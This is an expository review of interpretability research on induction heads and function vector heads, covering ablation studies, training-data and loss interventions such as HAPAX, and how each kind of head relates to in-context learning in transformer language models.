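Olsson and colleagues tested the translation head on one sentence in English, French and German. In the later versions, the head attended to the earlier word whose translation came next, jumping back and forth where the word order differed. It didn't always raise the logit of the correct translation directly, which fits its low copying score. They guess that later layers process its output further.

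"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tests a pattern-matching head on lines such as "April fish: 0". Each line has a month or a colour, then an animal or a fruit, then a number from 0 to 3 that labels the combination. When predicting the number after the colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on the labels of earlier lines with the same combination. An even spread over the earlier labels would give about 25%. After "January bird", it attended mainly to the line with "April fish" and much less to the one with "grey bird", although "grey bird" shares a word with "January bird".

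These behaviours resemble a looser form of induction, in which a head finds an earlier token similar to the current one and predicts something similar to what followed it. Literal copying may be a special case of this, just as translating English into English would be a special case of translation. Alternatively, a head may copy literally when it reads tokens directly and do something more abstract when earlier layers have given an English word and its French equivalent similar representations.

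Three selected heads out of 1,600 show that an induction head can do such things, but not how many heads do them or how much those heads lower the loss. The researchers didn't remove the three heads, so we can't tell whether the model needs them to translate. Olsson and colleagues claimed only that the examples make their hypothesis plausible.

Their last argument extrapolates from small models to large ones. Models of every size with more than one layer went through the phase change, formed induction heads and ended with about the same token-loss difference. They asked why, if the mechanism of in-context learning changed with size, none of the measurements showed it. They rated this as an argument by analogy and warned about extrapolating over many orders of magnitude. It is also weak because only a measurement sensitive to such a change would detect it, and they ran no ablations on large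 models and did not track few-shot accuracy. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, found likely induction heads in the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, but the presence of such heads in larger models was not in doubt.

### Function vector heads

In 2023 two groups proposed a different mechanism for few-shot learning. Todd and colleagues, in their paper on function vectors, and Hendel, Geva and Globerson, in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found that a model shown a few examples builds a compact vector that represents the task. Inserting this vector into the model's computation on a prompt without useful examples makes the model perform the task.

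The method of Todd and colleagues for finding the heads that carry this vector can be followed on the country–capital task.

1. Give the model many prompts, each with ten countries and their capitals followed by a new country, and average the head's output over them. Because the prompts involve different countries, the average keeps little about any one country and mostly reflects what they have in common.
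2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that France goes with Tokyo and Japan with Paris. The examples no longer demonstrate the task, and the model gets worse at completing "Peru".
3. Run the shuffled prompt again with the head's output replaced by its average from step 1.
4. Measure how much this raises the model's score for "Lima". The increase, averaged over prompts and tasks, is the head's function vector score.

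Literal copying can't produce "Lima" because the word is not in the prompt, but a function vector head can help by indicating that the answer should be a capital city.

### Two kinds of head and two measures

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, by Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, compares the two mechanisms in the same 12 models. These are seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads on each score as the induction heads and the function vector heads, which gives about 20 of each type among the 1,024 heads of the largest Pythia model.

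Induction heads and function vector heads hardly overlap. In seven of the twelve models, no head was in both sets, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. Function vector heads also tend to sit in slightly deeper layers. The two scores are still correlated. In most models, the typical function vector head has a higher induction score than about 90–95% of all heads, and the typical induction head ranks similarly high on function vector score.

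This correlation complicates ablation. In a model with 1,024 heads, a typical function vector head would rank between 50th and 100th on induction score, so removing the top 100 heads by that score also removes many function vector heads. The damage could then come from either kind. To separate the two effects, Yin and Steinhardt used ablation "with exclusion". When they removed heads in order of induction score, they spared the top 2% of function vector heads, and vice versa. They removed between 1% and 20% of all heads, replacing each removed head's output with its average over the task prompts.

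Yin and Steinhardt used 26 tasks to find the function vector heads and 19 different ones to measure few-shot accuracy, with ten examples in each prompt. Some heads ranked as both function vector heads and induction heads. When these were removed along with the rest of their kind, removing function vector heads did the most damage, but removing induction heads also did more damage than removing random heads. When the heads that ranked as both were left in place, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the difference between the effects of removing the two kinds grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two effects were about equal.

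The token-loss difference gave different results. In models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind of head affected it no more than removing random heads did. Above 345 million, removing induction heads affected it more than removing function vector heads did, though this gap narrowed as models grew. Which kind of head matters most therefore depends on how in-context learning is measured. Yin and Steinhardt think the choice of measure is the main reason their conclusion differs from the one drawn in 2022.

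Two features of the comparison favour function vector heads. First, their score measures how much a head helps with few-shot answers, whereas the induction score only describes where a head attends on random tokens. Using separate tasks for selection and evaluation guards against choosing heads that help only with the selection tasks, but heads chosen for their effect on few-shot answers would still be expected to matter more for those answers. Second, when a head scores high on both measures, ablation can't show which of its functions the model needed, and leaving it off the induction list treats it as a function vector head. However, the same exclusion applies in the other direction, and function vector heads outside the top induction heads still proved important, which is harder to attribute to how the comparison was set up.

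The size trend also lacks an explanation. Neither score changes with model size in a way that matches the ablation results, and Llama 2, one of the largest models in the set, has very low function vector scores. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that differences in architecture may be responsible.

### Why Crosbie and Shutova found induction heads essential

Crosbie and Shutova reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year earlier, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-Context Learning* (2024). They found that removing induction heads from language models reduced performance on a range of in-context learning tasks much more than removing random heads did. Bansal and colleagues (2023) had also reported that removing induction heads from a 66-billion-parameter model lowered its few-shot accuracy.

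The more likely reason for this disagreement is the overlap between induction heads and function vector heads. The choice of measure can't be the main reason, since both studies looked at performance on tasks. Yin and Steinhardt's first experiment gave a result similar to Crosbie and Shutova's, but it largely disappeared in the bigger models once they left the function vector heads in place. On this account, Crosbie and Shutova's measurements were sound, but some of the heads they removed were also function vector heads. This remains a conjecture for the 66-billion-parameter model, because the controlled comparison stops at 7 billion.

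The tasks probably matter too. The claim in Crosbie and Shutova's title is about pattern matching, and a model can often continue a pattern by copying from the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt's collection includes tasks such as translating a word into French or naming a country's currency, where the answer is usually not in the prompt. In later experiments on tasks that consist almost entirely of finding and continuing earlier material, models still depended heavily on induction heads.

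### Nested sequences and recall in order

A plain induction head has trouble when different tokens have followed the same token earlier in the context. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, using sequences of random tokens. They arranged the same few tokens into several chunks, such as a b c, b c a and c b a, and repeated the chunks in random order. Here c is followed by a in the second chunk but by b in the third, so the model has to work out which chunk it is in. In a harder version, they combined the chunks into larger repeating units.

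Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict both kinds of sequence from the context alone. Induction heads in their earlier layers attended about equally to all previous successors, but some in later layers came to pick out the successor from the matching chunk. The same difference appeared in ordinary language. In a text that mentions San Antonio and San Francisco and ends with a remark pointing to the Alamo, a late head attended more to "Antonio" after the final "San", while an early one split its attention about evenly between "Antonio" and "Francisco".

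When Saanum and colleagues removed all the induction heads, the accuracy of the two smaller models fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but became much less accurate. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads did little damage. The researchers defined induction heads by their attention on repeated random tokens, so it isn't surprising that these heads matter on such sequences. It is more informative that they also handle sequences in which the simple induction rule fails.

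Saanum and colleagues traced part of this ability to earlier heads. Simple classifiers trained on the outputs of several of these heads predicted with more than 90% accuracy whether the current chunk was the same as the one before it. One of these heads, in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, always attends to the previous token, as the textbook circuit requires. When the researchers removed it, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, but it almost lost the ability to choose the right one. In this model the previous-token head does more than the textbook account describes, and other heads evidently supply enough information for basic matching.

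In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) borrowed a method from research on human memory. They gave four models of 7–9 billion parameters a random list of 500 common words, repeated one word from the middle, and measured the probability the models assigned to the word that had followed it. They averaged over 5,000 orderings to remove the influence of meaning, then repeated the measurement after disabling either 100 heads with high induction scores or 100 other heads.

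| Base model | All heads working | Without 100 induction heads | Without 100 other heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.1% | 0.21% | 0.48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.17% | 0.03% | 0.27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.93% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06% | 0.01% | 0.09% |

Only Gemma gave the next word a sizeable probability, and the control ablation reduced it nearly as much as removing induction heads did. An even spread over the 500 words would give each 0.2%. The effects of the two ablations differ more clearly in the instruction-tuned models, which had extra training to follow requests. The instruction-tuned Mistral gave the next word a probability of 1.4% with 100 induction heads removed and 6.9% with 100 other heads removed. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some of the other heads normally suppress this kind of copying, so removing them strengthens it.

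A second experiment tested recall more directly. The prompt showed lists of 14 letters, each followed by an exact copy, and the model had to copy a new list. The instruction-tuned Llama model gave the correct next letter 98% of the time. Removing 50 induction heads reduced this to 28%, while removing 50 other heads reduced it to 90%. The instruction-tuned Qwen model fell from 97% to zero without 50 induction heads and made no errors without 50 other heads. The control failed with 100 heads removed, as Qwen scored zero without the other heads and 25% without the induction heads. Mistral and Gemma never learned the task reliably, so this evidence comes from two of the four model families.

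Bajaj and colleagues did not exclude function vector heads from removal. This confound is probably less serious than in Crosbie and Shutova's work, because every letter of the answer is in the prompt, but a model still has to recognise from the examples that the task is copying. The induction scores that Bajaj and colleagues report also do not separate heads very sharply. The averages over all heads are between 0.26 and 0.54, with little spread, so the heads they call induction heads may only be the upper end of a continuum in their models.

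### Models built by copying or reusing layers

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, October 2026) applies Yin and Steinhardt's method to three new models, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The first is an ordinary model with 36 layers and 3 billion parameters. The second started with 4 layers and grew to 36 during training, as the researchers repeatedly duplicated a block of four layers in the middle and let the copies train separately. The third is a looped model with 28 layers, which applies one block of eight layers twice in a row to get 36 layers of computation.

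In all three models, removing function vector heads damaged few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more. The split between the two measures thus holds in models trained by a different group on newer data, with the same ablation procedure. When Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of the heads, however, losing induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one on both measures, so how a model acquired its depth affects how much it relies on each kind of head.

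They also measured the damage at each position in a text after removing 9% of the heads. Removing function vector heads raised the loss early in the text, and the effect then stayed roughly constant. The damage from removing induction heads kept growing through the text, and in the grown and looped models it eventually exceeded the damage from removing function vector heads. This helps explain why the two measures disagree. The token-loss difference subtracts the loss at one position from the loss at another, so it largely cancels damage that is equal at both and captures damage that grows with length.

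In the grown model, twelve heads made up the top 2% by prefix-matching score at the end of training. Kapl and colleagues traced them through the duplications to four heads in the original 4-layer model. Ten of the twelve descend from two heads that had high scores before the first duplication. The ordinary model has no comparable repetition across its layers. Each model was trained only once, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

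### Why an ability arose

Removing a head from the finished model shows whether the model relies on that head now, but not how it came to do so. A head that no longer matters may have mattered a great deal earlier in training.

Yin and Steinhardt found signs of this in the Pythia models, examining eight checkpoints of each. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, whereas function vector heads became noticeable only at around step 16,000 and then strengthened gradually. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time the induction heads appeared. Many heads that became function vector heads had high induction scores at first and lost them as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

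Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures about how induction heads relate to function vector heads. They favour the first, in which the model learns the simpler induction mechanism early and later converts some of those heads to a more effective mechanism. This fits the order of events, but it doesn't explain function vector heads that never had high induction scores. In the second, a function vector head combines induction with something else, and its induction score falls because its attention becomes more varied. If so, function vector heads without much induction behaviour should matter less, but removing them did substantial damage.

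If the stepping-stone account is right, a model could not become good at few-shot tasks without induction heads, but removing them after training would do little harm to few-shot accuracy. Removing them would have the same result if the two kinds of head merely developed one after the other, so this ablation can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Olsson and colleagues ablated heads at every snapshot of their small models, but this shows only what each model needed at each point in its actual training. A model that never formed induction heads might have developed another way of using its context, or learned the same skill later. Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads still develop. Other researchers have since trained models under a loss that discourages copying.

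## Changing the architecture, the data or the loss during training

The first experiment to change training itself, in 2022, made induction heads easier to form, to see whether in-context learning would arrive sooner.

### Building the previous-token head into the architecture

Olsson and colleagues removed the need for a previous-token head in an earlier layer by changing how small models compute their keys. In their "smeared-key" models, each head mixes the key at position j with the key at the position before it:

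k′ⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own number α during training, and the logistic function σ turns it into a weight between 0 and 1. If the weight is 1, the head behaves like an ordinary one. If it is 0, the key at each position describes the preceding token, information that a previous-token head would otherwise supply.

In the earlier sequence A B C A B, if a full match between query and key scores 4, a head with a weight of 0 gives C 93% of its attention at the final B, as in the two-layer circuit. With a weight of 0.1, C still gets 88%. With a weight of 0.5, the head can't distinguish a position that holds B from one that follows B, so C ties with both Bs and gets only 31%. The new architecture therefore gives heads a shortcut to induction, but each head still has to learn to use it.

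If induction heads drive the rise in in-context learning, smearing the keys should make the rise appear in one-layer models and come earlier in deeper ones. Olsson and colleagues found that one-layer models with smeared keys gained in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models never acquire, and that smeared-key models with two or more layers gained it sooner than ordinary models of the same depth.

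This eases the worry that the 2022 window marks a general ability to combine layers. Even with smeared keys, a one-layer model can't combine attention layers, yet it gained in-context learning once its keys included the previous token. So in small models, access to the previous token is enough to produce in-context learning.

A head with smeared keys can use information about the previous token without being an induction head. For example, it could attend to positions that follow a certain kind of word, rather than matching identical tokens. The experiment therefore supports a family of mechanisms, of which induction is the simplest.

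The smeared-key experiment shows much less about large models, because the researchers built smeared-key versions only of small ones. If a large model forms other mechanisms in the same window, smeared keys would make its induction heads form earlier without revealing how much of the gain from context the other mechanisms produce, or how much they add later in training. The experiment also measured the token-loss difference, so it provides no evidence about few-shot accuracy.

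### A formula for the date of onset

Ordinary training settings also affect when induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text, varying the batch size and context length. They took the highest prefix-matching score of any head at each checkpoint and fitted three connected straight lines to these scores, for the flat start, the rise and the plateau. They defined the onset of induction heads as the point where the first two lines meet.

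They added six Pythia models, for a total of 35, and regressed the logarithm of the onset on the logarithms of batch size B and context length C. Expressed in tokens, the result is

N ≈ e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

With a batch of 16 texts and a context of 1,024 tokens, the three factors are about 574,000, 5.74 and 13.9. Their product is about 46 million tokens, or about 2,800 updates of 16,384 tokens each. When the researchers trained at these settings with three random seeds, the heads appeared on average after about 3,200 updates, or 53 million tokens.

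Both exponents lie between 0 and 1, so with a larger batch or a longer context, the heads form after more tokens but fewer updates. Doubling the batch size raises the number of tokens by 55% and cuts updates by 23%. Doubling the context length raises the number of tokens by 30% and cuts updates by 35%. The formula is a statistical fit, unlike the formation times that theorists derive for simplified models.

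The correlation between predicted and observed token counts is .986, but this overstates the formula's accuracy. The number of tokens is the number of updates multiplied by B × C, so B × C, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million, appears in both the predicted and observed counts. A stricter test is to leave out a fifth of the models, fit the formula to the rest and predict the number of updates for those left out. The formula then explained between 77% and 93% of the variance, depending on which models were left out, which is still good for a formula with two inputs.

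The null result for model size does not rule out a modest effect. Within the confidence interval, a tenfold larger model could form its induction heads up to about a quarter earlier or a third later, but this whole range is small compared with the effect of the training settings.

### Trying the formula on the 2022 models

Anthropic's small models read about a million tokens per step in contexts of 8,192 tokens, which makes B about 125. The formula gives 574,000 × 20.9 × 30.7, or about 370 million tokens, which takes about 360 updates. Olsson and colleagues reported the phase change at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, three to eight times later. Aoyama and colleagues obtained somewhat different exponents in a separate fit to six settings with three seeds each, but those exponents give about 400 million tokens, so the choice of fit doesn't explain the gap.

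The learning rate is a likely reason. All the models that Aoyama and colleagues trained themselves had the same peak learning rate and finished warming up after 10 million tokens, or 1% of training. Anthropic's small models warmed up over 1.5 billion tokens. If their learning rate rose in a straight line, it had reached about a quarter of its peak at 370 million tokens, so each update moved the weights much less than in the models behind the formula. The formula has no term for the learning rate. The Pythia models followed a different schedule, but all six had the same batch size and context length, so they add only one combination of those settings to the fit.

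The estimate also depends on how onset is defined. For Pythia's settings the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens, whereas the threshold that Aoyama and Wilcox used put the heads in the same models at about 2 billion. Some of that difference may be error in the formula, but much of it is probably because the formula estimates when the heads begin to form, and they reach the threshold well after that. Olsson and colleagues dated their window by changes in the in-context learning score, which also come after the heads begin to form. If the same factor of about 2.5 applied to their 2022 models, the formula's estimate of 370 million tokens would become about 0.9 billion, close to the start of the reported window.

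A context of 8,192 tokens is four times the longest one used in the fit. Aoyama and colleagues saw signs that very long contexts may delay the formation of induction heads, perhaps because the head has to find the right token among more distractors, but they didn't establish that the delay is systematic. The formula may explain why the 2022 models changed together, but it doesn't correctly predict when they changed.

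### How often and how reliably pairs repeat

Induction heads also need repetition in the training data. When Aoyama and colleagues trained models on contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens, no induction heads formed. Short passages rarely contain the same pair of tokens twice, so they varied the repetition directly by selecting passages with or without a repeated pair. More repetition made the score rise faster but had no significant effect on when the rise began. When only 30% of passages had repeated pairs, no heads formed.

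They then separated two properties of repetition. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the passage. Reliability is the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as before. In A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so frequency is 0.4. The second A is again followed by B, and the second E by F, but the second B is followed by E instead of C, and nothing follows the second F, so reliability is 0.5.

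Next they generated text from the word-pair statistics of real English, imposed chosen values of frequency and reliability on the second half of each 64-token passage, and trained 60 models, one for each combination. Reliability mattered more than frequency. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 produces as many repeated pairs as a frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1, but only the first combination led to induction heads. No model formed them when reliability was 0.1. The fitted boundary, at which the predicted best score is one half, is

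reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

The boundary falls from a reliability of 0.37 when a tenth of the tokens are repeats to 0.20 when half are.

The boundary doesn't hold for real text. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, passages of 64 tokens have an average frequency of 0.17 and an average reliability of 0.07, while the boundary at that frequency is a reliability of about 0.30. In passages of 1,024 tokens, the averages are 0.46 and 0.14, and the boundary is 0.21. Induction heads formed at both lengths, even though average reliability was below the boundary. The generated text applied the same repetition rate to every token, but real repetition is uneven. Names and set phrases recur far more reliably than common words, so copying nearly always works in some stretches even when the average is low. The finding that reliability matters more than frequency probably holds more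 widely than the thresholds do.

Finally, Aoyama and colleagues trained models on fully artificial languages. With moderate repetition (frequency 0.1, reliability 0.3), induction heads formed only when the language had a few very common words and many rare ones, grouped its words into categories, and let each word influence the next. With very high repetition, they formed for every language where each word influenced the next. For languages without that influence, the prefix-matching score stayed low, although other measures showed that the models were copying. Aoyama and colleagues do not explain this.

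### Adding copying exercises to the training text

If repetition produces induction heads, more repetition in the training data might improve in-context learning. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this with models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters trained on the Pile. They inserted exercises into the training stream, each made of 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. A second version repeated the tokens in reverse order, and a third mixed both kinds of exercise. At first an exercise preceded half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero over training. All versions used the same number of updates of the same size, so any benefit had to outweigh the loss of natural text.

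The exercises reliably raised the activity of induction heads but hardly changed few-shot accuracy. On 14 standard benchmarks, averaged over three seeds, the models trained on natural text alone scored 22.7, 23.6 and 24.2 in order of size, and the best version with exercises scored 22.5, 23.9 and 24.3. On a second group of 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or naming the next item in a series, the model trained only on natural text did best at 1 billion parameters. The backward exercises barely produced heads that copy backwards.

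Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. This hurt in-context learning more than removing random heads did, and the relative drop was largest in the models trained only on natural text. They conclude that those models rely on a few induction heads, whereas the exercises spread the same activity over many interchangeable heads. Each layer in these models has only 12 to 24 heads, so 2% can hardly be more than one head per layer. Removing so few would barely affect a model with many redundant copies, which fits their conclusion, but the result doesn't show how much the models trained with exercises depend on induction heads overall.

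The exercises probably had little to speed up. The 1-billion-parameter model read 65,536 tokens per update in contexts of 1,024. For those settings, the formula of Aoyama and colleagues gives an onset at about 110 million tokens, or about half a percent of the roughly 20-billion-token training run. Warm-up took 3% of the run and may have delayed the heads, but they would still have formed early without the exercises. The study shows that stronger induction heads don't by themselves improve few-shot performance, but it doesn't test whether a model could do few-shot tasks without them.

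### Tracing the heads back to training documents

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, asked which documents in ordinary training text cause the heads to form. Their tool is the influence function, an estimate of how a result would change if one training document counted slightly more. For a document z, the score is

I(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the document. H describes the curvature of the loss, and its inverse converts that gradient into an estimate of how training on the document changes the weights. The function f measures how well a chosen head performs induction, and its gradient ∇f converts the change in weights into a gain or loss in the head's performance. The researchers restricted the calculation to the weights of the head they were studying and approximated H, which is too large to compute exactly.

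Influence scores are only estimates, so they were checked by retraining Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters over the part of training in which induction heads form. Masking the gradients from the most influential documents, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating those documents made the heads form faster. Doing the same to randomly chosen documents made almost no difference. The heads eventually reached similar scores in all cases, so the selected documents affected only how fast the heads formed.

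Many of the most influential documents were repetitive and looked like noise, including XML files, LaTeX source, database records and a string that repeats the same few letters. This agrees with the finding that reliable repetition matters most. The top 10% of documents accounted for up to half of the influence, but they were spread evenly over the training steps, so no particular batch set off the change.

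Chen and colleagues also masked the gradients of 95% of the documents at random, and the induction scores still rose appreciably. If masking 95% of documents works like cutting the batch to a twentieth, the batch-and-context formula predicts that the heads should still form but need about three times as many updates. The abrupt rise therefore comes from the model responding suddenly to a signal that is present throughout training, not from an abrupt event in the data.

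Chen and colleagues report that in-context learning rose and fell together with the heads in these interventions, and they call this direct causal evidence for the 2022 hypothesis. But the interventions show the causal effect of the documents and don't isolate the effect of the heads. Text full of reliable repetition teaches a model to copy, and a model that copies better has stronger induction heads and also gains more from any context that contains repeats. Testing whether other kinds of in-context learning depend on the heads requires removing the reward for copying and measuring the in-context learning that remains.

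### Removing the reward for copying

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) changes the loss with a training method called HAPAX, named after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. The method leaves out of the loss every token that completes a pair already seen in the same context. If "Mrs Dursley" occurs twice and each word is one token, the second "Dursley" is left out. A repeated token that doesn't complete a repeated pair still counts, because an induction head can't predict it.

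HAPAX never rewards a model for copying the token that last followed the current one, and often penalises it, so the method trains models to avoid copying. For example, when "Mrs Potter" appears for the first time after "Mrs Dursley", the pair is new, so "Potter" counts in the loss and a model that predicts "Dursley" is penalised.

The researchers trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile, with the same random seed and the published Pythia settings. One used the ordinary loss, and the other used the HAPAX loss, which masked 13.2 billion tokens (31.7%). They tested copying on sequences of 25 random tokens followed by a repeat. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's, or about a third as high.

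Masking nearly a third of the tokens might have damaged the model by giving it less to learn from. The researchers therefore trained a third model with the same number of masked positions in each context, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, this model copied random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. The loss on held-out text was 2.70 for random masking, 2.67 for ordinary training and 3.76 for HAPAX. The choice of masked positions therefore caused the drop in copying. Training of the randomly masked model stopped at 5,000 of the 19,900 steps, so it can't serve as a control for results at the end of training.

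The sudden change in the heads disappeared as well. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, most of them in an early spike. In the HAPAX model, only one head did, and its score rose gradually over 1,800 steps. Six of the ten highest-scoring heads in the HAPAX model lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model. Two more pairs of models, trained with other seeds on different hardware and in a different numerical format, showed the same pattern, with eight and nine heads passing 80% under ordinary training and one and two under HAPAX.

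Before masking the loss, the researchers tried other methods, and the results show how strongly ordinary text pushes a model towards copying. When they penalised attention to the position that an induction head would read, the model attended to a neighbouring position and copied from there. When they reset the weights of any head whose prefix-matching score exceeded 0.3 to random values, a 160-million-parameter model ended up with three times as many induction heads as usual. Unlike masking the loss, neither method removed the training pressure to copy. Şahin and colleagues describe related work by Wang and Murfet (2026), who also changed the weight of individual tokens in the loss and could speed up, delay or prevent induction heads in a 3-million-parameter model.

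### Learning tasks whose answers are not in the prompt

Şahin and colleagues then tested both models on 34 tasks in which the model has to supply the answer instead of finding it in the text, such as naming a country's capital, forming a past tense or translating a word. Each prompt contained five worked examples. Some tasks have few possible answers, so the right answer often appears in one of the examples by chance. The researchers therefore ran the tasks again, using only examples whose answers differed from the correct one.

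| Model | Tokens masked | Accuracy, ordinary examples | Accuracy, target kept out of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 billion parameters | none | 20.6% | 15.1% |
| HAPAX, 1 billion | 31.7% | 19.5% | 22.1% |
| Stricter masking, 1 billion | 52.5% | 10.9% | 12.8% |
| Ordinary, 2.8 billion | none | 23.0% | 18.4% |
| HAPAX, 2.8 billion | 31.7% | 25.2% | 30.3% |

With ordinary examples, the HAPAX model did about as well as the ordinary model, even though it was poor at copying. It did much worse on tasks where the answer is an item from the prompt. For example, it picked the first of three listed words 19% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary model.

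The HAPAX model's lead when the target is kept out of the examples is less impressive than it looks, because this test rewards not copying, whether or not the model has learned the task. When the task is to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, keeping the target out means that all five examples carry the wrong label. A model that tends to copy will repeat that label, and a model trained not to copy will avoid it. Keeping the target out lowered the ordinary model's score on this task from 65% to 3% and raised the HAPAX model's from 17% to 37%.

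The fairer comparisons are on tasks whose examples rarely contain the target. On four tasks about word forms and meanings, the HAPAX model scored 39.8% and the ordinary one 30.3%. On eight translation tasks, they scored 6.1% and 4.3%, too low to say much about either model. But the HAPAX model was worse at capitalising whole words, scoring 59% against 78%. These results suggest no general loss in the ability to learn such tasks from examples.

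The timing supports this. In the runs with extra seeds, accuracy with the target kept out stayed below 3% until step 3,000 (about 6 billion tokens), then rose at the same time in both kinds of model. In the ordinary models, the token-loss difference had already peaked at step 1,600. Whatever causes models to start learning these tasks took effect at the same time whether or not the phase change came first.

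These results count against the strong form of Yin and Steinhardt's account, in which induction heads are a stepping stone to function vector heads. Function vector heads also developed under HAPAX, and removing them reduced accuracy on these tasks more than removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. Function vector heads can therefore develop without a burst of strong induction heads. A weaker version of the account remains possible, because the HAPAX models still had some prefix-matching heads and some ability to copy, which might be enough for function vector heads to develop.

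The stricter masking leaves this possibility open. In that version the researchers also masked near-repeats, such as the same word with and without a space in front, which they identified by comparing the model's token vectors. Copying accuracy fell by 89%, but accuracy on the 34 tasks also roughly halved with ordinary examples. Şahin and colleagues point out that, with the target kept out, the strictly masked model beat the ordinary one on 16 of the 26 tasks with a significant difference, though its average was still lower. The loss of more than half the training signal may explain the decline, or the last traces of copying may matter after all. Separating these explanations would require a model trained with a random 52.5% of tokens masked, but the random control covers only the 31.7% version.

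The models are also small and their accuracy is low. Tasks that need more than a one-word answer might depend on copying in ways that don't show up in these 34.

### What the token-loss difference was measuring

Under ordinary training with the extra seeds, the token-loss difference rose abruptly to 0.45 and settled at 0.42, close to the 0.4 nats of the 2022 models. Under HAPAX, the difference stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative. Repeated pairs are more common late in a text than early, so a model that has learned not to predict repeats does worse at the 500th token than at the 50th.

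By this measure the HAPAX models showed no in-context learning, although they could learn tasks from examples as well as ordinary models. Şahin and colleagues therefore recalculated the difference using only texts in which copying would predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. On those texts the ordinary model's score no longer jumped, and the HAPAX model did at least as well. They conclude that the sudden rise in the usual measure reflects copying. This conclusion also limits what Chen and colleagues can claim about in-context learning in general, because the documents they found most influential are those that teach copying.

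The recalculation is somewhat unfair to the ordinary model. It removes every token that copying predicts correctly but keeps the ones copying gets wrong, such as when the model predicts "Dursley" and the next word is "Potter". A model that copies will look worse on the remaining tokens, even if it uses the rest of the context just as well. This bias could hide a small jump in other abilities at the phase change. It is unlikely to account for most of the 0.4 nats, because the HAPAX models, which could learn everything except copying, showed no comparable rise on ordinary text.

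## Small experiments on how in-context learning appears

Nobody knows how well natural text can be predicted, so it is hard to tell from a language model's loss which strategy the model is using. Researchers who study how in-context learning arises have therefore trained small transformers on artificial sequences. Because they write the rule that generates the sequences, they can change one property of the data at a time, and for some rules they can calculate the best possible predictions exactly. If a model's loss stops falling at the level a cruder rule would reach, the model has probably learned the cruder rule. However, the results apply to language only by analogy.

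### Data that favour learning from the context

Models trained on ordinary text acquire in-context learning even though the text wasn't written to teach it. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause in the statistics of text. A rare word that has appeared once tends to appear again soon afterwards, which they call burstiness. Most words are rare, and a word's meaning can change with its context.

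They built sequences from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence showed eight images, each followed by a number as its label, and then a ninth image whose label the model had to predict. With Greek letters standing for the characters, a sequence might run

α 412, β 87, α 412, γ 1003, β 87, α 412, δ 5, β 87, α

and the answer would be 412. This sequence is bursty because its last character occurs three times earlier. A second character also occurs three times, so the model can't succeed by picking the most common label. In non-bursty sequences, the researchers drew all the characters at random, and the context was rarely any help. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the 12-layer transformer could solve a bursty sequence either by remembering the label or by looking back for it.

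The researchers used two tests to distinguish these strategies. To measure in-context learning, they showed the model two characters it had never seen, four times each, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random for that sequence. Guessing between the two labels gives 50% accuracy. To measure in-weights learning, they asked for the label of a familiar character that did not appear in the context, where chance accuracy is usually 1 in 1,600.

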